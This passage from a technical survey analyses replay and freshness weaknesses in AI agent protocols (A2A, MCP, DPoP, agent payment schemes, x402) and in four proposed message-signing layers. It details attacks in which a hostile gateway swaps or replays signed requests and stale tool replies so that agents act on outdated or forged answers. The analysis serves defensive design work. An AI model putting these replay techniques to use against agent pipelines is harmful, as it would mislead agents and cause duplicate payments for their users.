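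Suppose that in March a company signs a card that gives its purchasing agent's address. In June it moves the agent, signs a new card and lets the old domain lapse, and an attacker buys it. In October a planner looks up the agent in a public catalogue, which still has the March card. The signature is valid and the key is still in use, so the planner sends its orders to the attacker. If it had fetched the card from the company's own website over TLS, it would have received the new one.

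The card's version number doesn't prevent rollback. It is the agent's version, and no rule requires a client to reject a card with a lower number than one it has already seen. A client that wants protection from rollback has to store the highest version it has seen, and a client reading its first card has no earlier version to compare it with.

The company can withdraw the March card by revoking the signing key, because clients must not use expired or revoked keys. This also invalidates every other card signed with that key, so the company has to sign those again. Revocation works only if clients learn of it. A client that fetches the key from the company each time will find it gone, but the specification also lets clients keep their own store of trusted keys. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A describes ready-made functions for fetching the key and checking the signature. An operator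 who wants cards to expire has to add a date and the code that checks it. The date can go in an extension field inside the card, where the signature covers it.

A2A recommends standard HTTP caching for agent cards. If the caching headers are unaltered, a card with a five-minute lifetime won't stay in use for nine minutes, as an MCP tool list with the same lifetime can. But the card's signature doesn't cover those headers, so a hostile gateway can change them.

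An honest publisher can also mislead clients by mistake. When a cached card expires, the client should use a short label called an ETag to check whether the card has changed. The specification lets the publisher derive the ETag from the card's version number or from a hash of its contents. If the publisher uses the version number and changes the address in the card without increasing that number, the server will report that the card hasn't changed. A hash avoids this problem because it changes when the contents do.

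### Time and nonce in HTTP signatures

A2A and MCP both run over HTTP, so an operator can sign their requests and responses with the HTTP signature standard by Backman and colleagues. The signer chooses which parts of the message to sign, such as the method, the address and headers. To protect the body, the signer adds a Content-Digest header with a hash of the body and signs that header.

Three optional parameters concern freshness:

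- **created** gives the time of signing in whole seconds. The standard recommends it.
- **expires** gives the time after which the signer considers the signature too old. The receiver may still reject the signature earlier.
- **nonce** is a random value unique to this signature.

The HTTP signatures standard lets each application decide whether to set a maximum age, reject expired signatures or refuse repeated nonces, so a product that "supports HTTP signatures" may do none of these things. The rules come from a profile, a document that narrows a general standard for a particular use.

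A signature that covers only part of a message can also be valid for other messages. If it covers only the website and the path, it remains valid when somebody changes the body. A signature that covers no part of the message is valid for every message. Backman and colleagues therefore advise signers to cover enough to distinguish one message from another, in addition to using a nonce and timestamps.

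The same standard can protect a tool's answer. Suppose the harness asks a vulnerability service about version 4.2:

1. The harness sends the question with a Content-Digest header. It adds an Accept-Signature header, which asks the service to sign its response and include a nonce the harness has chosen.
2. The service signs the status and digest of its answer, together with the nonce. It also covers the method, address and digest of the request, each marked "req" to show that it comes from the request.
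3. The harness checks the signature against its own copy of the request and compares the nonce.

This catches both old and swapped answers. The service may ignore the request for a signature, so the harness has to treat an unsigned answer as a failure. Caching can also cause problems, because a stored response contains the first requester's nonce. The standard recommends that services either forbid caching these responses or mark them as dependent on the Accept-Signature header.

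The service should sign the request's parts themselves, not only the request's signature, even though that signature already depends on all of them. Backman and colleagues warn against relying on the signature alone because, with some algorithms, an attacker can construct a key under which an existing signature is also valid for a different message.

In A2A, the request's digest can serve as a nonce because the request body contains the messageId. If the client picks a long random messageId and never reuses it, a response whose signature covers the digest can't be older than the request. However, A2A doesn't require the service to sign the digest or anything like it.

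### OAuth tokens and the requests they travel with

Many agents log in to services with OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues an access token that other servers accept. The token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of fields called claims. The exp claim gives the token's expiry time, iat gives its time of issue, and jti gives it a unique identifier. The JWT standard makes all three optional, but the JWT profile for OAuth access tokens requires them.

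These claims describe the token, not the request, so if a token is valid from 9:00 to 10:00, a request that somebody copied at 9:05 still has a valid token at 9:50. *A2A security*, a guide from the gateway software vendor Tyk, recommends short expiry times, a cache of jti values and tokens tied to their sender. The cache suits tokens that an agent uses once. An agent sends an ordinary access token with hundreds of calls, and a server that refused a repeated jti would reject every call after the first.

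DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a key and each use of it to a request:

1. The agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token.
2. For each request, the agent signs a small JWT called a proof. It contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a new jti and a hash of the access token.
3. The server checks that the proof matches the request and the token, that the key matches the fingerprint, and that the proof is recent.

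An attacker who steals only the token can't use it, but one who copies the whole request can replay it until the proof becomes too old, unless the server also remembers each proof's jti. The DPoP standard permits servers to keep this record but doesn't require it, and notes that this may be impractical when many servers share an address but no storage.

A server can instead require a nonce. It rejects the first request and supplies a value, which the agent includes in a new proof. The nonce also helps against an attacker who briefly had access to the agent's key and signed proofs with future dates, because those proofs can't contain a nonce the server hadn't yet issued. The server may accept the same nonce in many proofs, so preventing reuse of a proof still depends on the jti record.

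A DPoP proof doesn't cover a request's body or query string. MCP and A2A's JSON-RPC binding send every call to a server with the same HTTP method and URL, so a proof made for "look up the price" is also valid for "place the order". A hostile gateway that reads the traffic could hold back the price request and attach that request's proof to an order. The server hasn't seen the proof's jti (its unique ID) before, so even a complete record of past proofs wouldn't reveal the swap. An HTTP signature that covers the body's digest would reveal it.

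None of this protects the tool's answer. A token or proof identifies the caller to the server, but the server sends its answer without any such evidence. Even if the agent logs in with a short-lived token, a new proof and the server's own nonce, a gateway could still deliver a "none found" answer from last month.

### Signed shopping requests

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use HTTP signatures to help online shops recognise shopping agents registered with a payment network. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* reports that both require a nonce and a tag that indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The tag keeps anyone from presenting a browsing signature as a payment signature.

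According to Visa's description of its protocol, each signature is tied to one website and one page, and every request is "valid only for a single use". A signature can't enforce single use, so someone has to keep a record of the nonces already used, and by default that is the shop. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the shop's main task as rebuilding the signed text and verifying the signature with the agent's public key, but a shop that did only this would accept the same request repeatedly.

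Many shops will leave the work to a company that filters their traffic. Lohe and Allen work for one, Cloudflare, and list its checks in this order:

1. The request contains a signature.
2. Cloudflare has the agent's public key, or can fetch it from the payment network's directory.
3. The current time lies between created and expires.
4. The nonce isn't in Cloudflare's cache of recent ones.
5. The tag is the right one for browsing or paying.
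6. Cloudflare rebuilds the signed text from the request.
7. The signature is valid.

The nonce check comes before the signature check. This is safe only if Cloudflare records the nonce after step 7 and looks it up again in the same atomic operation. The post doesn't cover either point, or whether Cloudflare's data centres share one cache.

The post's example signature is valid for 3,600 seconds, from `created` to `expires`. At 50 requests a second, the cache would need room for 180,000 nonces. RSNC's *RFC 9421 HTTP Message Signatures*, the documentation of a service that accepts signed requests from payment agents, describes an eight-minute window, which would require room for 24,000 nonces at the same rate.

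The example's signature also covers only the website and the path. Suppose a gateway holds back a signed request to view a product page and, within the hour, sends the shop its own request with the same signature. It can change the method from reading to submitting, add a body, or alter whatever follows the question mark in the address, such as the product number. The signature is still valid, and the shop hasn't seen the nonce before. RSNC's example also covers the method and the body's digest, which stops the first two changes.

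Payment requests can contain further signed objects in the body. The documentation of the Legal Context Protocol, a separate project intended to connect with Visa's, describes one signature for the agent, one for the consumer's identity and one for the payment. The shop also has to check that the signed parts belong together, or somebody could put last week's payment object into today's request. Mastercard tells merchants to check "nonce binding" and a hash of the payment credential in addition to the payment object's signature.

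These protocols protect the shop from old requests but don't similarly protect the agent from old replies. When the agent asks for a price, it signs the request, but the shop replies with an ordinary, unsigned web page.

### Mandates with deadlines

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, comes closer to protecting the buyer. It uses signed statements called mandates. In its first version, the merchant lists the exact goods and price in a cart mandate and signs it together with an issue time, an expiry time and a unique identifier. The suggested lifetime is five to fifteen minutes. The user then authorises the payment by signing hashes of the cart and payment details, together with a nonce and the recipient's name.

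A cart mandate is therefore a signed answer with a deadline, like the offer to sell monitors at €198 until 14:10. If a gateway delivers this morning's cart in the afternoon, the agent can see that it has expired. The merchant's signature doesn't cover the agent's question, so the agent still has to check that the goods in the cart match what it asked for.

When the user won't be present to confirm the cart, an intent mandate describes what the agent may buy and until when, which may be days away. Suppose the mandate permits 20 monitors from either of two shops by Friday. Each shop sees the mandate for the first time, finds it valid and sells 20 monitors. The expiry date doesn't limit the number of purchases, so the agent's harness or the payment provider has to keep a record that covers both shops. Unique identifiers in the cart mandates don't prevent this, because the two carts are different.

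### Single use on the ledger in x402

x402 is a protocol for paying for web content and services, usually in a digital currency such as the dollar-backed USDC. Its name comes from the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". In the common version for a fixed price, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The agent requests a report. The server replies with status 402, the price, the address to pay and the number of seconds within which the payment must go through.
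2. The agent signs a transfer that names the payer, the payee, the amount, an earliest and a latest time, and a random 32-byte nonce.
3. The agent repeats the request with this signed transfer attached.
4. The server, or a payment service called a facilitator, checks the transfer and submits it to the blockchain.
5. The currency's program on the blockchain checks the times and the nonce, moves the money and marks the nonce as used.

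The ledger checks single use here, so neither the seller nor the agent needs a replay cache to prevent a second transfer. The seller still needs to wait for each request's transfer to succeed before delivering the report. If an agent attaches one signed transfer to ten simultaneous requests, all ten may pass the check in step 4, because the ledger hasn't yet marked the nonce as used. Only one transfer will succeed, so a seller that delivers as soon as the check passes could give away nine reports.

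An honest agent, by contrast, can pay for a report and not receive it because the report gets lost on the way back. If the agent resends the same signed transfer, the ledger rejects it, and a simple server will report a failed payment. If the agent signs a new transfer with a new nonce, it pays twice. The server should therefore store the nonce with the report it sold and return the report on a retry, just as a payment service returns a stored outcome for a known idempotency key. It should also check that the retry comes from the buyer, because otherwise anyone with a copy of the transfer could collect the report.

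The signed transfer identifies the seller but not the product. If two reports cost the same, a gateway could move the payment from one request to the other. The signature also doesn't cover any of the response, so the agent could pay correctly for today's price list and receive last month's.

### The protocols compared

In the table, "response" means the content that the agent asked for.

| Protocol | Fields that bear on freshness | Obligation | Who checks | Does it cover the response? |
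|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A messages | messageId | Field required, duplicate check optional | Receiving agent | No |
| A2A notifications | taskId, status time | taskId required, status time optional, handling of duplicates recommended | Client | No, a fixed credential identifies only the sender |
| A2A Agent Cards | Key identifier, with no date for the signature | Signing optional, verification recommended | Client | The card only, without an expiry |
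| HTTP Message Signatures | created, expires, nonce | created recommended, the others optional unless a profile requires them | Receiver of the signed message | Yes, if the service signs it, and the signature can also cover the request |
| OAuth access tokens in JWT form | exp, iat, jti | Required by the access-token profile, optional in JWTs generally | Server that accepts the token | No |
| DPoP | iat, jti, hash of the token, server's nonce | First three required when the agent presents a token, nonce required if the server demands it, record of jti values optional | Server that accepts the token | No |
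| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay | created, expires, nonce, tag | Nonce and tag required | Shop, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf | No |
| AP2, first version | Expiry times, identifier of the merchant's signature, nonce in the user's authorisation | Expiry required in cart and intent mandates | Merchant and payment companies | The merchant's offer, until it expires |
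| x402, fixed price | Earliest and latest time, nonce | Required in the signed transfer | The currency's program on the blockchain | No |

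## How well do the proposed signing layers for agents resist replay?

MCP and A2A leave their ordinary messages unsigned. Four proposals from 2026 add a signature or MAC, a nonce and a timestamp:

- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signing every MCP message in both directions.
- *Breaking the Protocol* proposes AttestMCP, an extension that adds a MAC to MCP messages.
- Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks signed messages from users before it allows an agent's tool calls.
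- Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes Proof-Carrying Messages, which agents send each other together with evidence for their claims.

MCPS, Sharif's proposal, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. Version 01, dated 21 August 2026, expires in February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The IETF's status page for the first version, from March, listed it as an individual draft and showed no sign of consensus.

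MCPS doesn't fit the current revision of MCP either, because it depends on an opening handshake that MCP dropped about three weeks before Sharif's new version appeared. The client and server exchange credentials during that handshake, and then each signs a hash of it to show that nobody removed the security settings.

### What each design signs

An MCPS sender puts the message into a standard form and hashes it. It then signs the hash together with a timestamp, a random 16-byte nonce and the identifier of its "passport", a certificate that links the sender's key to one server address. A call copied to a different server fails because the passport names the wrong address.

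AttestMCP, described in *Breaking the Protocol*, adds the server's name, a timestamp, a 32-byte nonce and a MAC to each message. The paper doesn't explain how the client and server agree on the MAC key, and its example certificate doesn't contain one. AttestMCP clients remember the nonces they receive, but the paper doesn't describe a similar record on the server. Without one, a gateway could copy a payment call and deliver it twice within the validity period, so a developer would have to add that record.

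In aiAuthZ, only the user's messages have a MAC, which covers the user, the session, a hash of the content, a nonce and the time. For a tool call, the agent's software instead sends a service token and the identifier of the user's latest verified message, and the gateway checks that this message is still active.

Tying each call to a recent human instruction means that a call copied yesterday will fail. But one instruction often leads to several tool calls, so its identifier can't be single-use. Somebody with a copy of "pay €500" and the service token could resend the call while the instruction is still active. The gateway's policy and rate limits would still apply, but a second €500 payment may satisfy both. The active period is also a problem for an agent that works for three days on one instruction, because the user would have to keep sending new messages.

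In PCM, a separate service called the attesting signer holds the signing key instead of the agent. It records the agent's tool calls and signs the agent's messages. The signature covers the sender, the recipient, the request, the evidence and any authority the agent is using. The signer also sets the timestamp and nonce, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't prepare messages with future timestamps.

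### Whether a reply fits the question

None of the four designs puts a digest of the request in the reply. aiAuthZ does not sign tool results, so a gateway could return an old result, such as last month's "none found". A PCM message has no standard field to identify the request it answers, although the designer of a message type can add one.

MCPS does better because the server signs the whole reply, including the request identifier that MCP already requires. If a gateway swaps the replies about versions 4.1 and 4.2, the identifiers won't match. If it changes the request, the client's signature won't verify.

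MCP lets a client reuse an identifier once a request is no longer pending. Suppose the harness asks about version 4.1 in request 7, and a gateway holds back the signed reply. The harness gives up, reconnects and restarts its request numbering. Two minutes later it asks about version 4.2, again in request 7, and the gateway delivers the held reply. The signature is valid, the identifier matches, the reply is only two minutes old, and the harness has never seen its nonce. Long random identifiers would prevent this, because the new request would have a different identifier and the gateway couldn't change the one the server signed in the old reply.

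Random identifiers don't stop a gateway that has its own passport for the service:

1. The harness asks about version 4.2 under a random identifier.
2. The gateway holds that request and asks about version 4.1 in its own name, using the same identifier.
3. The service signs "none found" with that identifier.
4. The gateway passes this reply to the harness, which takes it as the answer about version 4.2.

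The attack works because the signed reply names the service but not the client it was meant for. MCPS has an optional protection in which the sender also signs a value unique to the TLS connection, so a reply made for the gateway's connection would fail on the harness's connection. But every reply would also fail if an honest company gateway decrypted the traffic and opened a second connection to the service. If the reply's signature instead covered a digest of the complete signed request, including the client's passport identifier and nonce, it would stop the attack and still work through an honest gateway.

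### Small errors in the checks

A receiver following Sharif's steps checks the timestamp, looks up the nonce, checks the sender's passport, verifies the signature, and then stores the nonce. Because the lookup and the storage are separate steps, two copies of a message that arrive together can both pass. At MCPS's highest trust level, the receiver also contacts a revocation service between those two steps, which gives the second copy more time to arrive before the nonce is stored. The developer can prevent both copies from passing by making the last step an atomic check-and-store. Kodathala's gateway does this in a shared database after verifying the signature.

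MCPS accepts messages for 300 seconds by default, plus 60 seconds for clock error. Operators can set the main window to between 30 seconds and an hour. The draft explicitly rejects timestamps that are too old but gives no separate limit for future ones. It also requires receivers to keep nonces for at least the window plus the clock allowance, but does not specify when that period starts.

If a developer counts a nonce's retention period from receipt, a message from a sender whose clock runs fast could be replayed after the nonce is deleted, while its timestamp is still valid. The draft separately recommends deleting nonces once their timestamps fall outside the window, which avoids this. The receiver should also limit how far ahead a timestamp can be.

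MCPS correctly requires receivers to recognise repeated messages by their nonce rather than by a hash of the complete message. It signs messages with ECDSA, whose signatures consist of two numbers, r and s. If (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a fixed public number. An attacker can therefore replace s with n − s, which changes the message's bytes but keeps the signature valid. A receiver that compared hashes would treat the changed copy as new, whereas one that checks the nonce would detect the repeat because the nonce is the same in both copies.

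### What happens when the record is full

AttestMCP keeps 1,000 nonces for each server and accepts messages for 30 seconds. *Breaking the Protocol* doesn't specify what a client does when the record is full. If it deletes the oldest nonce and messages arrive at a steady rate r, it remembers each nonce for 1,000 ÷ r seconds. A copy can then get through for

gap = 30 − 1,000 ÷ r seconds

whenever r is above about 33 messages a second.

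| Messages a second from one server | Time until the client deletes a nonce | Time in which it would accept a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 seconds | None |
| 33 | 30 seconds | None |
| 50 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

The table assumes accurate clocks. If the server's clock ran 30 seconds fast and the client accepted its future-dated messages, each message would stay valid for 60 seconds, and the gap would begin at about 17 messages a second.

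One agent will rarely receive 33 results a second from one server, since each language model call typically takes half a second to two seconds, but a client shared by a hundred agents could easily exceed that rate. Because each server has a separate record, a busy or hostile server can't push out another server's nonces.

MCPS tells receivers to limit the rate of incoming messages and delete expired nonces first. As a last resort, it lets them delete the least recently used nonce, which would allow the message that carried it to be replayed. It doesn't recommend a size for the record of nonces.

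PCM also limits its record, by default to 4,096 nonces per sender with a window of 300 seconds. When the record is full, the receiver deletes the entry that arrived first. To reject copies of messages whose entries it has deleted, it applies the timestamp cutoff described earlier, which Ghosh calls the floor, separately for each sender.

At 50 messages a second, 4,096 nonces cover about 82 seconds, so a legitimate message that arrives 100 seconds late is likely to be rejected despite being well within the five-minute window. This problem starts above about 14 messages a second, a lower rate than in AttestMCP. But the agent can ask the signer to replace a rejected message, whereas an AttestMCP client might accept a replayed copy.

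### Restarts and replicas

MCPS lets a receiver keep nonces in memory and has no rule for restarts, so a receiver that crashes could accept replays of messages from the last six minutes. AttestMCP has the same problem for up to 30 seconds if the client keeps its record in memory. Kodathala's gateway can restart safely as long as the separate database that stores its nonces keeps them. For development on one machine, the gateway can instead store nonces in its own process.

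PCM assumes that a receiver may lose its entire record of past messages. Each new record includes its creation time, and the receiver rejects messages signed before then. A receiver that restarts with an empty record at 10:03 will refuse a replayed message signed at 10:02. It will also refuse a legitimate message signed at 10:02 that was still in transit, and the sender will have to request a new one.

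| | MCPS | AttestMCP | aiAuthZ | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has a signature or MAC | Every MCP message | MCP messages | Messages from users | Messages between agents |
| Link from reply to request | Signed request identifier | No request digest | None for tool results | None by default |
| Default window | 300 seconds, plus 60 for clock error | 30 seconds | 300 seconds | 300 seconds |
| When the record is full | May delete the least recently used nonce | Not specified | Depends on the database | Raises a cutoff |
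| After a restart | Not specified | Not specified | Safe if the database keeps its nonces | Rejects messages from before the restart |
| With several replicas | Suggests a shared database | Not specified | Requires a shared database | Requires a shared record |

### The at-most-once theorem

Ghosh proves that a PCM receiver accepts each message at most once, even if the receiver restarts with an empty record. The theorem assumes that the receiver has set a window W, all its replicas share one record, and a message's timestamp is never ahead of the receiver's clock when the message first arrives.

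Suppose the receiver has accepted a message with the timestamp t and recorded its nonce. When a copy arrives, one of four things must have happened to that nonce:

| What happened to the nonce | What rejects the copy | Why the check works |
|---|---|---|
| It is still in the record | The nonce check | The receiver finds the same nonce. |
| The receiver deleted it because it was too old | The time check | The receiver deletes it for age only after t < now − W, and the copy can only get older. |
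| The receiver deleted it to make room | The floor | The deletion raised the floor to at least t, and the floor never goes down. |
| The receiver lost it in a restart | The start time | The receiver accepted the message before creating the new record, so t is earlier than the start time. |

The assumption about timestamps matters only in the last case. Suppose the signer's clock is 60 seconds fast. At 10:00:00 the signer signs a message with the timestamp 10:01:00, and the receiver accepts it a second later. The receiver then crashes and restarts at 10:00:30 with an empty record. A copy arrives at 10:00:40. Its timestamp is later than the restart and only 20 seconds ahead of the receiver's clock, so it passes every check and the receiver accepts it again.

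In this example the window lets the copy through, although Ghosh's theorem describes the window as absorbing clock error. The receiver could prevent this by adding the largest clock error it allows to the new record's start time. With an allowance of 60 seconds, the start time would be 10:01:30 and the receiver would reject the copy. To cover every timestamp the default window accepts, the allowance would have to be 300 seconds, so the receiver would refuse honest messages for about five minutes after each restart.

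The second case also depends on the receiver's clock never moving backwards.

The theorem doesn't cover a receiver that restores an old copy of its record. The copy has its original start time but lacks the latest nonces, so the receiver should set a new start time after a restore.

PCM's reference software, Tracekit, doesn't by itself meet the assumption about replicas, because each process keeps its own record. Ghosh tells operators to send all messages from one sender to the same replica.

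The theorem limits how often a receiver accepts one message, but not how often the requested action happens. In Ghosh's main example, Alice allows an agent to refund up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and the agent requests a refund of $120. An attacker who controls the agent can ask the signer for a second message with the same request. The second message has a new nonce and its $120 is also below the $200 limit, so the receiver can accept both and refund $240. To prevent this, the receiver has to track the total refunded or require a unique identifier for each refund.

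A legitimate retry also gets a new nonce, so all four designs still need an idempotency key or a similar record to prevent repeated actions.

### How much of this has been tested

PCM has the most evidence on replay. Ghosh built a benchmark of 926 messages from runs in which real tools tested software, fetched web pages and wrote files. A program then changed or reused some of these messages to produce 712 false or otherwise unacceptable ones. Of these, 50 were replays, with ten of each kind:

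| Kind of replay | PCM accepted | HTTP signature model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same nonce again | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sent to another receiver | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Outside the time window | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| After the receiver restarted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| At or below the floor | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The HTTP signature model used a five-minute window and an in-memory nonce cache. It failed after restarts because the cache was empty, and it failed the last test because it had no floor below which to reject messages whose nonces it had dropped. The standard leaves both choices to the developer, so other simple implementations could fail the same way, but the failures don't show a defect in HTTP signatures themselves.

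Ghosh also designed PCM and the benchmark, and the five kinds of replay correspond closely to the checks in PCM. The tests ran on one computer, with the signer and the tool software in the same process. They don't show how PCM behaves when clocks disagree or several replicas receive messages at once, conditions that the theorem assumes don't occur.

PCM accepted ten of the other unacceptable messages. In five, the sender cited a software test that had passed before a code change made it fail. In the other five, the sender cited a file's contents from before a second write. The messages were new and the evidence was genuine but out of date. Ghosh suggests that receivers reject evidence if its oldest record is too old. Checking the newest record would not work, because a sender can always add a recent one.

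The other designs have much less evidence on replay. Kodathala reports 58 passing unit tests, some of which cover signatures and nonces. Kodathala also tested 15 language models on eight attacks, and no attack succeeded with the gateway in place. The gateway's policy blocked the dangerous calls, so this result doesn't measure replay protection.

*Breaking the Protocol* reports that AttestMCP reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios, but none of the four attack types tested was a replay. Much of the improvement came from separating servers and labelling the origin of requests. Nobody had formally verified the design, and the experiments included no attempts to bypass it. Sharif mentions 75 tests of one MCPS implementation and 53 of another, but the draft doesn't describe their results. The case for replay protection in AttestMCP and MCPS therefore rests mostly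 on their written designs.

### Whether agents need signatures on every message

If an agent connects directly to one tool server, a signing layer may add little protection against replay. TLS already stops someone on the network from replaying ordinary data over a new connection. If the server also supports idempotency keys, a copied payment call won't cause a second payment while the server remembers the key. The agent and the server can still misuse messages, but signing would do little to prevent this because each would have its own signing key.

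Signing also adds work for operators, who have to issue, protect and replace keys, and it requires both sides to read each message the same way. Ghosh wrote two separate programs to verify PCM messages, and in the first full run they disagreed on five of 879 messages. All five involved inputs such as the number 1e400, which one program read as infinity and the other rejected. Ghosh fixed this by making both programs reject such numbers, but developers of other systems would have to find and fix similar differences.

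Sharif argues for signing because TLS protects a connection, not a message. This matters most when a gateway decrypts the traffic. An idempotency key does not stop an attacker from replaying last month's "none found" reply, but the agent could detect the replay if each signed reply were tied to the request it answers.

*Breaking the Protocol* argues that TLS is insufficient because an attacker might take over a server. That attacker would probably also get the server's MAC key and could produce new messages with valid nonces. A stronger reason for adding a MAC is to protect against a gateway or log reader that can copy messages but doesn't have the key.

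TLS also doesn't cover stored messages. When a worker collects Friday's order from a queue on Monday, TLS confirms only that the order came from the queue, so the worker needs the planner's signature to verify who wrote it. A signing layer that accepts messages for only five minutes after signing still needs one of the arrangements for long waits described earlier.

Stored PCM messages also carry a replay risk, because PCM checks whether authority had expired when the signer signed the message, so that an auditor gets the same answer years later. An old message can therefore pass every check except the replay check, which a program can't run without a replay record. Ghosh requires a program that skips this check to report that it did so, and forbids anyone to act on the result.

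In a chain of agents, TLS identifies only the agent at the other end of the connection. If planner A sends an instruction through agent B to agent C, C can tell from its connection that B delivered the instruction, but not that A wrote it. A signature from A can show that A wrote it, provided the signature also names C or includes a chain of delegations leading to C. Like the agents that Laws and colleagues studied, C would still need its own record of accepted messages to avoid accepting the instruction twice if B resends it.

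For a gateway between one agent and one service, the existing HTTP signature standard seems a better starting point than any of these four designs, because it can already tie a reply to the exact request. The operator would still have to add a durable nonce record and a rule for restarts. PCM makes more sense for chains in which one agent has to check what another did, because an agent can put a valid signature on a false claim. In Ghosh's benchmark, the HTTP signature model therefore accepted all 192 messages that made false claims without forging the evidence.
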